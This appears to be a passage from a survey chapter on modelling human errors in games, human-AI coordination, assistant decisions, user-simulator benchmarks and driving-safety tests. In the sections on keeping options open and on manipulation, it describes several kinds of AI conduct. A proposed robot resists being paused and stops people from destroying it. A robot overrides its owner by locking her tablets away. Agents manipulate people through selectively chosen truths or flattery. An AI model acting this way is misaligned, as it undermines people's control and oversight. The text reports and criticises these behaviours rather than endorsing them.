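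In level-k thinking, each player above level 0 chooses the best response to a player one level below. In the game of chicken, if a level-0 driver tosses a coin to decide whether to swerve, a level-1 driver swerves to avoid a 50% chance of a crash. A level-2 driver expects this and goes straight. Two level-2 drivers will crash because each wrongly believes the other is level-1, although each reasons correctly from that belief.

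In the *cognitive hierarchy* model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, each player instead expects a mixture of all lower levels. They found that an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning fits many games. With that average, a level-2 driver expects to meet a coin-tosser 40% of the time and a level-1 driver otherwise. This makes p 20%, so the level-2 driver swerves, as do drivers at all higher levels.

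*Quantal response equilibrium* applies the noisy-rational formula to both players at once. Each makes errors and correctly allows for the other's errors, so p has to satisfy

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(1 − 10p)))

With β = 2, p is about 18%.

| Model of the other driver | Chance of going straight | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium in which both randomise | 10% | Either |
| Level 1 | 0% | Go straight |
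| Level 2 | 100% | Swerve |
| Cognitive hierarchy, whole population | 11% | Swerve |
| Quantal response, β = 2 | 18% | Swerve |

An agent that mistakes a level-2 driver for a level-1 driver loses 10 instead of 1, while the opposite mistake earns it 0 instead of 1. If the other driver can only be level 1 or level 2, the agent should go straight only when it is more than 90% sure of facing level 1.

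### Exploiting an error without becoming exploitable

The same trade-off arises in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so it earns an average of 0.25 a round. But if the opponent adapts by always playing scissors, always playing paper loses 1 a round. The equilibrium mix, a third of each, averages 0 against any opponent, so it is safe but can't exploit the first opponent's preference for rock.

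An agent can compromise by playing paper with probability q and the equilibrium mix otherwise. It then earns 0.25q if the opponent keeps to the habit and risks losing q. If the agent thinks there is a chance x that the opponent has already switched to scissors, its expected earnings are

q × (0.25 − 1.25x)

These are positive whenever x is below 20%, so an agent that trusts its estimate of x should always play paper below that point and the equilibrium mix above it. A value of q in between makes sense only if the agent doubts its estimate and wants to limit the possible loss.

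There is also a better way to limit the loss than this simple blend.

| Policy | Earnings if the habit continues | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium mix | 0 | 0 |
| Paper with probability 1/3, equilibrium mix otherwise | 0.083 | −0.333 |
| Paper 2/3, rock 1/3, no scissors | 0.167 | −0.333 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

The policy in the third row earns twice as much as the blend for the same risk, because it drops scissors, which loses to the opponent's most frequent move. Ganzfried calls a policy *ε-safe* if its worst case is at most ε below what equilibrium play guarantees. The third-row policy is the best ε-safe reply to this opponent for ε = 1/3. Such policies can be found with *restricted Nash response*, in which the opponent follows the agent's model with some fixed probability and otherwise plays the best reply to the agent. Ganzfried reports that some settings of this probability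 make an agent much harder to exploit while giving up only a little profit.

These definitions apply only to two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. For other games, Ganzfried proposes *safe equilibrium*. The agent assumes that the other player tries to hurt it with probability ε and otherwise plays the reply that is best for that player. The agent then plays its own best reply to this mixture. In Chicken, a hostile driver always goes straight. If ε is below 10%, the agent can keep playing the equilibrium in which it swerves 90% of the time, and above 10% it should always swerve.

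The safe-equilibrium policy can also be a compromise between the Nash policy and the policy with the best worst case. In a game about guarding one of three targets, the Nash policy guards the second target 47% of the time, and the policy with the best worst case guards it 1% of the time. For ε between about 0.31 and 0.57, the safe-equilibrium policy guards it 37% of the time.

The designer has to choose ε, and Ganzfried suggests larger values where lives are at stake, as in driving. But a tired driver is careless rather than hostile, and a car that planned for malice would probably wait far too long at junctions. If the agent has a model of the driver's likely errors, Ganzfried's method can use that model in place of the hostile player. Ganzfried's *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) handles mistakes the agent has already seen by assuming that the opponent is otherwise as rational as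 possible.

### Partners' mistakes are harder to plan for

An opponent's mistake usually helps the agent, but a partner's mistake hurts them both. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games in which an agent wrongly expects a person to play perfectly. The person's error raises the agent's payoff from the expected 3 to 7 in the competitive game, but lowers the players' shared payoff from the expected 8 to 1 in the cooperative game.

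This is a problem for *self-play*, in which an agent learns by playing against or alongside copies of itself. Carroll and colleagues tested it on a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. They recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained a program to imitate the players. They then trained an agent to work with the imitator and compared it with two kinds of agent that had trained only with other agents.

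Sixty people recruited online each played with one of the three kinds of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than either alternative. It did better in three kitchens and about as well as the better alternative in the other two. In one ring-shaped kitchen, the other agents kept trying to go round in a particular direction, colliding with people until the people gave way.

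The advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around the stubborn agents. The accuracy of the human model also mattered. A planning agent with an exact model of its simulated partner did well, but one with a slightly wrong model got stuck in loops.

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. The imitator behaved erratically, and training with any erratic partner might make an agent more adaptable. They thought this unlikely, but later agents learned to cooperate with people without any human data, which makes it more plausible. Fictitious co-play, for example, trains an agent with a varied pool of simulated partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent with partners that followed deliberately different conventions. In one kitchen, the agent scored higher with people than an expert human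 partner did, though the difference was only just significant.

Carroll and colleagues had also suggested training a single agent in many kitchens, so it would have to learn general ways of cooperating. In 2025, Kunal Jha and colleagues did this with a vast range of computer-generated kitchens and reported that their agents worked better with people than agents trained by rival methods.

Training with a pool of simulated partners prepares an agent only for the kinds of behaviour the pool includes. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and makes only tomato soup. An agent trained by fictitious co-play ignored this preference and added onions, which made the soup worthless. The paper proposes adding simulated partners with preferences that the game's scoring does not reward. Designers therefore do not need recordings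 of people, but they still have to guess how people might differ from an efficient player.

### Staying close to human play in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory but can rarely win without cooperating. Players move simultaneously, and in the "no-press" version they cannot talk. DORA, an agent trained by self-play, beat strong humans in a two-player version but did badly in the full seven-player game unless the other players were copies of itself.

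Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built an agent, Diplodocus, that looks for good moves but pays a penalty for departing from human habits. After enough search, the probability of a move a is approximately

P(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

Here τ(a) is the probability that a program imitating people would make the move, Q(a) is the move's expected value, and λ sets how much weight imitation gets. This is the noisy-rational formula with β = 1/λ and an added preference for moves people often make. If people make the better of two moves only 10% of the time and its expected value is 1 higher, a player with λ = 1 makes it 23% of the time, and one with λ = 0.1 almost always makes it. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) had already shown that a player with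 a suitable λ predicts human moves as well as pure imitation does and plays much better.

Diplodocus models the other players with a range of λ values but uses a very low one for itself, so it predicts human habits in others without copying them. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, each game had six people and one program, so an equal share of the score would be about 14%.

| Agent | How it expects others to play | Average score |
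|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, two versions | Like people, but with fewer blunders | 27% and 26% |
| BRBot | Exactly like the program that imitates people | 23% |
| DORA | Like itself | 13% |

Each program played 50 games, and the standard errors were 3 or 4 percentage points. The advantage over self-play is clear, but the tournament alone does not show whether Diplodocus is stronger than BRBot or the best human players. In a larger set of games among programs, Diplodocus scored 28% to 29% and BRBot 18%, which suggests that it is a mistake to expect people to blunder as often as the model that imitates them.

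Cicero, also from 2022, played the full version of the game, in which players negotiate in ordinary language, and ranked in the top 10% of participants. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) reports that a later language-model agent, Richelieu, did even better.

### Predicting chess players and helping them

Chess websites often make a program easier to beat by limiting how many moves ahead it searches, but this does not make it play much like a person. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) found that search-limited versions of the program Stockfish matched at most 41% of people's moves. Even the shallow versions predicted strong players' moves better than weak players'. Leela, a program that learned by self-play, matched at most 46%. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also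 trained nine versions of a program called Maia, each on 12 million games by people of similar skill, and these matched up to 53%.

Maia is now mainly of historical interest. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports 57.1% accuracy for its successor, Maia-3, on a test where the original scores 51.6%. Perfect prediction is impossible because the same person does not always make the same move in the same position. In *Otter* (2026), a predictor given the clock times and earlier moves matches about 56% of moves, while a version given only the position matches about 48%. Models can also adapt to individual players. According to *Matilda* (2026), an earlier method needed at least 5,000 of a player's games, while the method in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) needs about 20.

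*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) tested whether modelling the other players helps an agent play with a weak partner. Each side in a chess game had a strong program and a weak one, and a coin toss before every move decided which of the two would play. The weak program was a version of Maia that imitates players who are better than only about 20% of those on Lichess. One side's strong program was Leela. The other side's strong program used models of the other players to look two moves ahead, allowing for the weak programs' likely mistakes.

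This second team scored 66.5%, counting a draw as half a win, although its strong program scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. On average, each of the strong program's moves lowered its team's chance of winning by 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But its weak partner's moves lowered it by only 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. The strong program gave up a little accuracy to reach positions its partner could handle, and it also set traps for the other team's weak player.

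The strong program's median score fell to 53.3% when its weak partners imitated 23 individual people and it had only a general model of players with similar ratings. It still clearly won with 18 of the 23. Another agent, trained to play alongside Maia, lost when its partner was a weakened version of Stockfish about as strong as Maia. This suggests that a helper needs to account for the kinds of mistakes its partner makes, not just how many. No people took part in these games, so the benefit to humans is untested.

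### When to inform, remind, ask, defer or override

Outside games, a helper often has milder options than acting for someone. It can tell her something she never knew, remind her of something she has forgotten, ask what she wants or defer to her. It can also override her. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) notes that people often tell an assistant what result they want without saying which decisions it may make alone.

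Asking a question is worthwhile if its expected benefit exceeds the burden of the interruption, and a similar test applies to running a computation. Suppose an assistant is 80% sure that its user wants the morning train. The right ticket has a value of 10, and asking subtracts 1 and gets the right answer 95% of the time.

| | Book without asking | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong ticket is useless, and loses 10 | 6 | 8 |
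| Wrong ticket is easy to exchange, and is still worth 5 | 9 | 8.75 |

The assistant should ask only if the ticket is hard to exchange. It has more reason to defer to the user if she may know something relevant that it can't see, such as a meeting missing from her calendar.

The memory-aware assistant described earlier could assume that users would believe its reminders. Often, though, people have to check a suggestion before accepting it. A programmer may reject a good rewrite of a large program because reading it would take all day. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model this by making a suggestion less likely to be accepted the more it changes:

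P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ × (gain − ρ × d²)))

Here d is the size of the change, ρ is how hard the user finds it to evaluate changes, and κ is how decisively she responds. With κ = 1 and ρ = 0.3, she accepts a small change (d = 1) with a gain of 2 about 85% of the time, but a large one (d = 5) with a gain of 6 only 18% of the time. The expected gains are 1.7 and 1.1, so the assistant should suggest the small change.

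The assistant also has to learn ρ. Suggesting a tiny or enormous change reveals little about it, because almost anyone can evaluate a tiny change and almost everyone rejects an enormous one. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the most informative suggestion is always one that the user will probably reject. In one of their examples, the user would accept it about 17% of the time.

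A new planner considers how a rejection would change its next suggestion. In a simulated task with four possible goals and five suggestions, it reached the user's goal in 51.5% of runs, compared with 21.5% for a planner that also learned about the user but planned only one suggestion ahead. In a two-step task, the new planner succeeded 81.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% for one that looked equally far ahead but ignored what it would learn from the first response. When changes were easy to evaluate, the new planner had no advantage.

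The simulated users followed the planner's model of them. A rejected suggestion also used up only one of the available turns, whereas a real programmer loses the time spent reading it. If an assistant often makes suggestions it predicts a programmer will reject, she may learn to stop reading them.

### Keeping people's options open

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a robot that does not try to infer what anyone wants, and so avoids some of the problems of learning preferences from behaviour. Instead, it tries to keep people able to achieve many different goals. With the setting they favour, a person's power is

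power = log₂ Σ C(g)²

where C(g) is the probability that she would reach the goal g if she had it, reduced for delay. Someone who can certainly reach any one of four goals has a power of 2 bits. The full objective combines this measure across people and over time, with extra weight for those who have the least power.

C(g) takes the person's mistakes into account, so more options are not always better. For a noisy-rational person choosing from a menu of k actions that lead to different goals, the best menu size is about

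k = exp(β) − 1

With β = 2 the robot would offer six options, and with β = 1 it would offer two. If it mistook a careful user for a careless one, it would withhold options she could have handled.

Mistakes also determine how often the robot should ask for confirmation. Heitzig and Potham consider someone who gives an order and has a fixed chance of making a mistake each time she speaks. The robot carries out the order if she confirms it every time she is asked. Otherwise, she starts again. When each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%, their formula gives the following results.

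| Chance of a slip | Best number of confirmations |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0 |
| 10% | 1 |
| 30% | 2 |
| 50% | 0 |

At 50% her answers are random, so asking again only wastes time.

The design also has less welcome consequences. The robot would usually let people pause it, but not if pausing it took away too much of the help they rely on. It would usually stop them from destroying it, because they would then lose its help permanently. It would give a person something dangerous only if it expected that she would probably not harm herself with it. These results come from very small mathematical models and informal arguments, and nobody has yet tested the design with people. The design also still needs an accurate model of how people with each possible goal would behave.

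### Manipulation and paternalism

An agent can use a model of someone's weaknesses to help her or to exploit her. If an assistant's model predicts that its user will give in to temptation, it can suggest the back street, which avoids the doughnut shop, before she leaves for the café. A doughnut seller with the same model could send her a voucher as she reaches the shop door. In the chess experiments, one strong program used the same model of weak players to help its partner and to trick its opponent. A more accurate model would have made the program better at both.

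Forbidding lies doesn't solve the problem because, as Mirsky and colleagues point out, an agent can change someone's decision by choosing which true things to tell them. For example, a robot trying to get its owner to use the nearer shop can say that the shop is open without mentioning that its bread is stale. A warm or confident manner can also make people trust an agent more than its record justifies.

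Good intentions can lead to paternalism. Suppose a robot is 95% sure that its owner has taken her tablets and forgotten doing so. A second dose carries a loss of 100, and a missed dose carries a loss of 10. She follows a reminder 90% of the time, whether or not it is correct.

| Robot's action | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Say nothing | 95 |
| Remind her that she has taken them | 9.95 |
| Lock the tablets away | 0.5 |

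Locking the tablets away scores highest because the table counts only her health, which effectively gives a value of zero to her control. Reminding her is better if the designer values her control at more than 9.45.

As a safeguard, Mirsky and colleagues recommend judging an agent by whether people rely on it when they should, rather than by whether they approve of it. This removes a reason to flatter users, but it requires knowing when relying on the agent would have been right. They also want users to be able to limit what an agent may do and to challenge its reasons. However, people tire of repeated requests for approval and may lack the time or knowledge to judge them. An explanation can also make a suggestion more persuasive without giving the real reason for it.

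Heitzig and Potham recognise that their robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate. They suggest penalising any difference between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the robot's model predicts. The penalty would discourage this kind of deception, but it doesn't cover false beliefs about anything else.

Gilboa's test could apply to influence as well as to choices. If the user would still follow a suggestion after learning how the assistant chose it and what it left out, the assistant has probably not manipulated her. The doughnut seller's voucher would often fail this test, and the back street would usually pass. The test depends on an honest account from the assistant, so someone else may need to check that account.

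The robot could ask its owner in advance, when she is thinking clearly, whether she would want the tablets locked away. Her answer would be better evidence of how much she values control than the designer's guess. But it would cover only situations she had foreseen, and she would need a way to change her mind that the robot could not mistake for forgetting.

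## Testing agents with simulated people who make mistakes

Before an assistant reminds people to take their tablets or overrides their decisions, its designers need to see how it copes with users who forget things, explain themselves badly and lose patience. Recruiting people to test every new version is slow and expensive, and some mistakes, such as taking a second dose or cutting in on a motorway, are too dangerous to stage. Designers therefore often train or test agents with a *user simulator*, a program that plays the part of a human user. If the simulated user makes too few mistakes, or the wrong ones, the agent can look better or worse than it is.

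### A benchmark with a simulated customer

Early user simulators followed fixed rules. The one in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) picks a goal at random from a file, and the agent has to discover it through conversation. Language models later replaced the rules and made the conversations much freer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to play the customers of a shop and an airline in 165 tasks.

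1. The simulated customer receives an instruction that the agent can't see. It describes who the customer is, what they want and what mood they are in.
2. The customer and the agent exchange messages. The agent also has a copy of the company's rules.
3. The agent uses software tools to look up records and change them. The customer sees only the agent's messages.
4. The customer ends the conversation. A program then checks that the company's database matches the one correct result, and that the agent told the customer everything they had asked to know.

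In one task, a customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's rules allow either the return or the exchange, but not both. Davis prefers whichever saves more money, and wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else and mentions both $54.04 and $41.64. This check is fast and needs no human judge, but an agent that returned the bottle without asking Davis to confirm would break the shop's rules and still pass.

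Yao and colleagues measure consistency with *pass^k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts. An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts scores 75% for k = 1, 54% for k = 2 and 21% for k = 4. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its *pass^8* score was about 25%.

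The simulated customer's wording changes from one attempt to the next, so pass^k also counts the simulator's mistakes against the agent. If the customer asks for the wrong thing in 5% of conversations, even a perfect agent will succeed eight times in a row only 66% of the time.

### How an easy customer raises the score

Suppose a refund requires four facts, and the agent asks for each missing one 90% of the time. A customer who states all four at the start always gets the refund, while one who states only the first gets it 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time. A simulated customer's patience can also raise the agent's score. If each of the agent's attempts to fix a problem works 60% of the time, a customer who leaves after one failure gets help 60% of the time, and one who allows three attempts gets it 94% of the time.

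Simulated customers tend to be clear and patient. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the customer in τ-bench ends the conversation only when it has achieved its goal. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared how 146 people and simulated users planned trips, meals, gifts and lessons. People more often built up their requests step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at once, except when choosing gifts. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that assistants scored substantially lower when tested with more realistic simulated users trained on real conversations.

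However, clarity alone may not raise a strong agent's score by much. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 375 tasks from later versions of τ-bench, changing only the model that played the user. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% across seven simulators. The simulators' most common fault was giving information before the agent had asked for it, against their instructions, as when one customer opened with a name and telephone number. This fault lowered the agent's success rate by only 4 percentage points on average, and the direction of the effect varied. Straying from their goal was a rarer fault but lowered the success rate by about 52 points.

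In successful conversations, early disclosure still reduced the agent's tool calls by about one on average, so the agent passed with less of the information-gathering that the task was meant to test. Overall, 24.4% of the successful conversations contained at least one breach of the user's instructions, which the success rate alone would not reveal.

### People in place of the simulator

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in all 165 original τ-bench tasks. Three separate groups covered every task, and the agent was always GPT-5.2. They then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as customers and scored each model from 0 to 100 on how closely it resembled people.

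The score is the average of six parts. Four of them compare features of the customers' messages, using the formula

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's figure and H is the human one. For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a similarity of only 6.7. The fifth part compares how often the agent succeeded with people and with the simulator, on tasks grouped by difficulty. The sixth compares the ratings they gave the agent. The table shows the scores of the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, and of people compared with one another.

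| Part of the score | Examples of what it compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, repetition | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information | How much the customer reveals, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | Questions, hesitation, disagreement | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations, changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Task outcomes | The agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 |
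| Ratings | Efficiency, smoothness, willingness to use the agent again | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Average | | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Communication style accounts for about 7 points of the 17-point gap between people and DeepSeek-V3.1. Some features of style, such as how often a customer uses dashes, probably have little effect on whether the agent completes the task. A designer who only wants to predict success rates should therefore look at the component scores as well as the average.

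The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. Most of the general-purpose simulators produced higher success rates, up to 77.8%. Four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people produced lower rates, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the instructions rather than to greater realism. Some of the human customers may also have misread their instructions, which would lower the agent's score even if the agent made no mistake. The researchers used a language model to filter out careless role-playing, but it probably missed some.

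Simulated customers also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1 overestimated people's ratings of how human-like the agent was by 55% of the rating scale, and their ratings of the agent's overall performance by 18%. However, it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

The results of the benchmark's automatic check differed even more from people's judgments. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. A customer can't see the database and may not notice a wrong entry, so these differences aren't all errors in the check. Some may come from faulty tasks, since later audits found problems in the original benchmark. *ARGUS* (2026) uses a corrected successor, τ³-bench.

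More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Newer GPT models tended to score higher, but the other families showed no consistent trend. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 61.7. Prompting a model to be less polite and more hesitant didn't solve the problem either. On 50 tasks, the prompt lowered the share of GPT-5-mini's messages that were polite from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But it also made the model express uncertainty roughly twice as often as people did, and its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

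The participants in this experiment were playing a role, lived in the United States and mostly spoke English as their main language. Someone who has really lost money may be angrier and more persistent than someone playing a role. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then testing the agents with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking stays the same.

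### Whose behaviour does the simulator match?

A simulator can represent some users much better than others. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria complete 18 of the shop tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, defined by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the agent's success rates with people and with that simulator.

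| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
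| Nigeria, 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference between the two American dialects remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among older people, though that group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

The simulator underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on some moderately difficult ones. Part of this is probably chance. If the agent failed a task five times out of five, it had probably been slightly unlucky, so it would be likely to do better on that task in any new test, even with the same simulator. This kind of chance can't easily explain the difference between dialects, because both groups worked from the same pool of tasks.

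### Users who make the task harder

In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) built a simulator with four kinds of difficult behaviour. The simulator still eventually gives the agent all the necessary information, and the researchers reran any conversation in which it did not. The table shows how far the agents' success rate fell, as a share of their rate with a cooperative user, averaged over five models and two benchmarks, τ-bench and MultiWOZ (a set of travel and restaurant bookings).

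| Behaviour | Example | Fall in success | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for an unavailable service | Wants a window seat when the booking tool can't choose seats | 12% | Looking up the same instructions repeatedly |
| Going off topic | Asks for sightseeing tips while booking a train, and complains if ignored | 29% | Leaving the booking unfinished |
| Impatience | Becomes abusive after a delay or a refusal | 11% | Apologising instead of working |
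| Incomplete messages | Writes "Book train, 2" or sends half a sentence | 18% | Inventing inputs that the tools don't accept |

The models differed widely, which the averages do not show. On τ-bench, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded 45.5% of the time with cooperative users and 45.1% with impatient ones, but only 39.5% with users who went off topic. Combining two difficult behaviours could reduce success more. On MultiWOZ, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate fell from 92.7% to 76.1% with users who both went off topic and sent incomplete messages.

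The size of these drops depends partly on the test's limit of 30 steps per conversation, some of which the agents used to answer small talk or complaints. Shim and colleagues judged 30 steps sufficient, but a higher limit might have helped the slower agents. All five models are now old, so the kinds of failure are more informative than the percentages.

A small model trained only on cooperative conversations succeeded with 91.6% of cooperative users but only 61.2% of users who asked for unavailable services. Adding difficult users to the training data raised success with users who asked for unavailable services to 85.7%, without lowering success with cooperative users.

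A designer also needs to know whose mistake caused a failure. If a customer gives the wrong order number and confirms it twice, the agent may have done nothing wrong. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) therefore tracks each of the customer's goals separately and labels failed goals differently from customer errors.

### When the simulator trains the agent

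An agent trained with a simulator may learn behaviour that works with the simulator but not with people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant that differed only in their simulated user. One copy practised with an ordinary language model instructed to act like a user. Another practised with a version of that model trained on people's messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

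In one test, 283 people each worked on a piece of writing with two anonymous assistants and chose the better reply at every turn. The assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of its comparisons with the original, untrained assistant, so the training made no detectable difference. The assistant trained with the WildChat simulator won 58.1% against the original and 57.3% against the other trained assistant.

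Training with the role-playing model nevertheless appeared to work when the first assistant was tested with that same simulator, as its score from automatic judges rose from 68.5 to 88.5. With the WildChat simulator, it scored only 72.9, compared with 82.5 for the assistant trained on that simulator. Testing an agent with a simulator it was not trained on is therefore an inexpensive way to reveal this kind of overfitting.

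A larger simulator model helped only if the researchers had trained it on people's messages. The experiment with people covered only writing. In automatic tests, the advantage was not statistically significant for mathematics or programming, where success depends less on understanding the user.

These results are compatible with the poor scores of the specially trained simulators on τ-bench. A τ-bench customer has to follow a detailed instruction through a long conversation, whereas a WildChat user has only a general aim, so a simulator that suits one role may be useless for the other.

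### Dangerous drivers and reference drivers

Tests of automated vehicles use models of human drivers for two purposes. The first is to create hazards. A simulated driver can cut in without looking or run a red light, and without such mistakes the car would rarely face an emergency. The second is to set the standard for passing. The tester asks whether a good driver, facing the same hazard in the automated car's place, would have avoided the crash. If this reference driver were as distracted as many real ones, the car could pass while causing crashes that an attentive driver would have avoided.

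UN Regulation 157, approved in 2021, requires that systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. According to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), the regulation's guidance treats a collision as preventable if a simulated "skilled and attentive" reference driver would have avoided it.

In the guidance, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a danger, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and 0.6 seconds more to reach full braking at 0.774 g. Suppose the automated car is doing 60 km/h when a car doing 40 km/h starts to move into its lane. The gap initially shrinks by 5.6 metres every second. It would shrink by about 6.4 metres before the model driver started braking and another 3.6 metres during braking, so the model driver needs a gap of about 10 metres to avoid a crash. A crash that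 began with a gap of 12 metres would therefore count against the automated car, but a crash that began with 8 metres would be excusable. If the model driver took half a second longer to react, it would need almost 13 metres, and both crashes would be excusable.

The Fuzzy Safety Model, another model of good driving, instead brakes early and gently to avoid braking hard later (*A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance*, 2023). Simplifying the traffic can also change the test result. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* compared driver models on recorded events and on the same events reduced to a few numbers. The effect of simplifying them depended on the type of event, the driver model and the test criteria.

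*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a stricter pass mark. Unlike any real driver, Waymo's reference driver is never drunk or tired and always has their eyes on the conflict. Its response time varies according to a model fitted to recorded human driving. The simulation also gives it an unfair advantage by trying braking, swerving left and swerving right, then keeping whichever turns out best.

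In reconstructions of fatal crashes where someone else caused the emergency, this reference driver prevented 84% of the risk of serious injury. Waymo reported in 2022 that its automated car prevented 93%. This suggests that the car handles such emergencies at least as well as a very good driver, but Waymo designed the car, the reference driver and the test. The company requires its car to match or beat the reference driver across groups of similar situations, not in every one, so a group with a good average could still include a few bad results.

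New UN rules extend the idea of a reference driver to fully driverless vehicles. A UN forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The law firm Bennett Jones, in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, says that the rules, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, require a vehicle to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This is a higher standard than an average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. UN News (2026) reports that virtual test tools must also meet strict credibility criteria and that manufacturers must keep monitoring their vehicles on the road.

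Customer-service benchmarks such as τ-bench treat simulated people only as a source of difficulty for the agent. The agent passes if the database is correct at the end, but even an excellent agent may fail if the customer is confused enough. Comparing the agent with a good human clerk who dealt with the same customer would show which failures were preventable.

### Biases in a simulated bushfire

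Emergency planners also need to predict people's mistakes. On 7 February 2009, bushfires in Victoria, Australia, killed 173 people and injured 414. The emergency services had expected most people in the affected areas to leave before the fire arrived, but most did not. *The role of cognitive biases in reactions to bushfires* (Arnaud, Adam and Dugdale, 2017) proposed simulating residents as BDI agents whose beliefs are subject to human biases.

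They read 30 witness statements and set aside the half that did not describe the events of the day. In the rest, they looked for dangerous situations, traced each one to a decision and matched the decision to known biases. They wrote three of the biases as pseudo-code. Each agent gives each of its beliefs a probability from 0 to 100.

- *Neglect of probability* sets a small probability to zero if the event seems unimportant, and raises it sharply if the agent dreads or longs for the event. It lowers medium and high probabilities.
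- The *Semmelweis reflex* makes an agent that is certain something is false ignore reports of it until it has heard enough of them.
- *Illusory truth* multiplies the weight of a report by the number of times the agent has heard it.

One resident was sure that no fire could come from the west while the wind blew from the north, and he ignored a friend's warning that one was coming. Suppose an agent like him needs three reports before it reconsiders, and gives each report a weight of 20. It ignores the first two. The third raises the probability of such a fire from 0 to 3 × 20 = 60, and neglect of probability then lowers it somewhat. These numbers are invented because the pseudo-code doesn't specify how many reports are enough, what counts as a small probability or how far to change one.

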